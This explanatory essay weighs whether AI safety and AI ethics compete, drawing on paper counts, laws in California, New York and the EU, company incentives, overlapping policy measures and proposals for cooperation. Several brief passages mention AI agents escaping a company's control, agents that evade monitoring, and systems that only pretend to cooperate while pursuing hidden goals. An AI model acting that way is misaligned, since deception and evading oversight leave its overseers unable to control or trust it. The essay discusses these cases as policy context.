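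Counts of published papers are an indirect measure of where researchers have put their effort. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as mixed. Safety research had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. However, they counted work on making ordinary systems more reliable as safety, so the totals are a poor guide to how much work concerned superintelligence. Papers also differ in cost, since a safety team that trains its own models may spend far more on each one than a researcher who interviews rejected job applicants.

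Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field. The links between the fields depended on a few people, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share to 90.7%. This separation fits the idea that the two concerns draw on separate resources, but it would also appear if two groups applied to the same funders and never spoke to each other.

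The fields mostly ignore each other in print as well. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far they engage with the other field and combine its concerns with their own. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. The exact counts are uncertain. When the researchers checked all the unusual cases themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores. But the public quarrel of 2023 clearly doesn't represent what most researchers write.

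### Lawmakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of distraction in lawmaking, where the distraction argument should be strongest because legislators' time is limited. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He was concerned about the burden on the state's AI companies, and he also objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could do as much damage. Concern about other AI harms was therefore one reason for rejecting a bill meant to prevent catastrophe, which is nearly the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts.

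Later laws have dealt with both. The EU's AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring and the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, with some exceptions. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice. The EU has since added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which addresses the kind of harm Grok's users caused and applies from 2 December 2026. In its 2025 session, California passed one law requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. New York also passed a law on the largest models that year.

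These laws show that a legislature can handle both problems, but attention to one might still weaken the response to the other. California might have passed a stronger law on chatbots if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. A clear case of distraction would be a bill on present harms that lost its place in the timetable to a bill on future ones. Bills on present harms often face more ordinary obstacles. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, then postponed it in 2025 after businesses objected to the cost of complying.

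The critics' best example is probably the British government's 2023 summit, where extinction and other extreme risks took up much of a short agenda. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that international meetings deal with global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming instead of local air pollution. Their argument is not entirely convincing, because companies sell the same biased software in many countries. Still, the summit lasted two days, and its agenda matters less than what governments do in the following years.

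### What companies gain

The last version of the argument is that AI companies talk about distant dangers to avoid responsibility for present ones. It doesn't depend on a shortage of attention. Bristow and colleagues list what a company could gain from such talk. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors and recruits. Executives can look responsible by asking for regulation of future machines, while nobody asks about copyright, surveillance or the pay of the workers who label their data. Strict rules could also burden smaller competitors more than the large companies that helped to write them.

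Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down their risks. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint alleging that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted everyone to worry about its technology would have little reason to silence its staff. These examples weaken the accusation but do not refute it, because a company could suppress an engineer's specific warning while publicising a vague one from its chief executive.

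The difference between vague and specific warnings suggests a way to test whether companies talk about distant dangers to avoid scrutiny. If they do, they are likely to prefer promises that nobody can enforce, and their warnings are likely to make it harder to hold them to account for what they have already done.

The events of 2026 fit the first prediction better than the second. The White House accord with AI companies was voluntary, which would suit a company that wanted to look careful without taking on any obligations. But a government that disliked binding rules would also produce a voluntary accord, whatever the companies wanted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. A slowdown could cost his company sales if it applied to Anthropic, or protect the company's position if it mainly held back competitors. Either way, it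 would do little for a job applicant whom an existing program had rejected.

The second prediction has held up poorly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published details of how it had lost control of its agents, and California used those admissions in its lawsuit. Because the danger was no longer distant, warning about it also meant admitting the company's part in it. Companies can still use predictions about superintelligence to divert attention from existing harms, but this works less well once the kind of system they warn about has harmed someone able to sue.

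Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more modest complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for AlgorithmWatch. They write that they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that extreme positions on superintelligence lead to bad analysis and so to weak governance. On this view, the problem is how people discuss the future. A rule that specifies who is accountable for an AI system, for example, would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

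### Which measures serve both

If the same measure reduces both dangers, supporters of one concern have less to fear from attention to the other. Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can take the other's place. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* advises readers to assume that claims that one concern distracts from the other are false unless shown otherwise. That assumption is too broad as a general rule, because whether attention to one concern harms the other depends on the measure.

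| Measure | Effect on existing harms | Effect on the danger from an AI system's own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products keep hurting people | Reveals small losses of control before larger ones |
| Outside audits | Find biased decisions and weak consent checks | Find agents that evade monitoring |
| Liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Deters reckless tests, up to what the company can pay |
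| A right to appeal automated decisions | Gives a rejected applicant a second hearing | Almost none |
| Research on hidden goals in AI systems | Little, unless the same methods expose bias | Could detect a system that only pretends to cooperate |
| Open release of model weights | Helps outside researchers, but also fraudsters | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |

The first three measures serve both concerns, but how well they do so depends on the details. If a law requires companies to report only incidents that could kill dozens of people, they won't have to tell the regulator about a program that wrongly rejects thousands of tenants. An auditor looking for discrimination needs records of real decisions, while one checking whether an AI agent might escape needs a secure place to run the model. Both need a legal right of access to the company, so they have good reason to campaign for it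 together.

Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate. If a careless test could do $1 trillion of damage and the company is worth $100 billion, its owners stand to lose only a tenth of that amount. Liability can still make companies take small failures more seriously, and large failures may have the same causes.

Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument that would make the two concerns almost the same. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and greed, which people have reason to correct anyway, so they need not spend much on studying superintelligence. But people have to know which failings to correct, and finding out may itself require studying superintelligence scenarios. And if every possible disaster is put down to human failing, even one caused by an honest mistake by careful engineers, people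 can't use the argument to decide what to do.

The two concerns conflict most clearly over the open release of model weights. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics research on open-weight models tends to focus on liability and accountability, while safety research focuses mainly on misuse. Open weights let independent researchers look for bias without asking the developer's permission, and they make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. They also let users remove the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it.

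Concern about existing harms supports both sides of this conflict, since a model without safeguards also helps fraudsters and people who make sexual images of their neighbours. A compromise would be to release small models openly and give approved researchers access to the most capable ones. Someone would have to approve the researchers, and X's treatment of AlgorithmWatch shows why the researchers would not want the company to do it.

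Monitoring creates a similar conflict. A developer that reads its users' conversations can catch someone planning an attack, but people worried about surveillance have spent years trying to stop companies from collecting this kind of record.

### Cooperation without agreement

Sætra and Danaher propose that both sides adopt the methods companies use to manage risk. A company lists its risks, places each on a grid by likelihood and impact, and decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. On their tentative grid, extinction from runaway AI is unlikely but has a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact. They compare this to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its whole business is no longer viable. Competent managers would put both problems on the agenda.

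The grid would at least make people say whether they disagree about likelihood or about impact. It is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on each problem. A category called "very high impact" could include both a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everybody, and "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a million. The grid also assumes that a single manager is in charge of all the risks and bears all the losses. Society has no such manager, and the people who profit from an AI system are often not the ones it harms.

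Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid. Sætra and Danaher accept that choosing which risks to measure is partly a political act, and that people who see talk of extinction as a cover for a sinister agenda are unlikely to join a discussion with those who promote it. They quote Emily Bender, who wrote that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

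For such cases, Sætra and Danaher mention a less demanding proposal by Stix and Maas, which asks people to support the same policy for different reasons. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. One group could support an audit law to catch discriminatory software and another to catch deceptive agents, without either conceding anything about superintelligence. Sætra and Danaher give algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as possible subjects for such agreements. They think the chance of even this limited agreement with the harshest critics may be slim.

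People have already cooperated in this way. Bristow and colleagues point to joint letters calling for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, for restrictions on deepfakes made without consent, and for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. They also suggest a government can give different teams responsibility for different risks, so nobody has to settle which risk matters most before starting work.

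If the two groups agree on a policy without settling their reasons for it, the agreement can fail when the policy has to be applied. Suppose they win an audit law, and the new agency can afford to examine either 50 hiring programs or one frontier model. If the law does not set a priority, the groups will have the argument they postponed. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on details in advance, such as a minimum share of the budget for each kind of audit. If they agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI", companies can endorse it too without changing what they do.

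Research that would support more detailed agreements is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 59 of the papers they examined as serious attempts to connect the two fields' problems. Many of these dealt with whose values an AI system should learn, a question on which each field has something the other lacks. None dealt with protecting AI systems against deliberate attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. That topic concerns both fields, since tampering with a hospital's software can create both an ethics problem and a safety problem.
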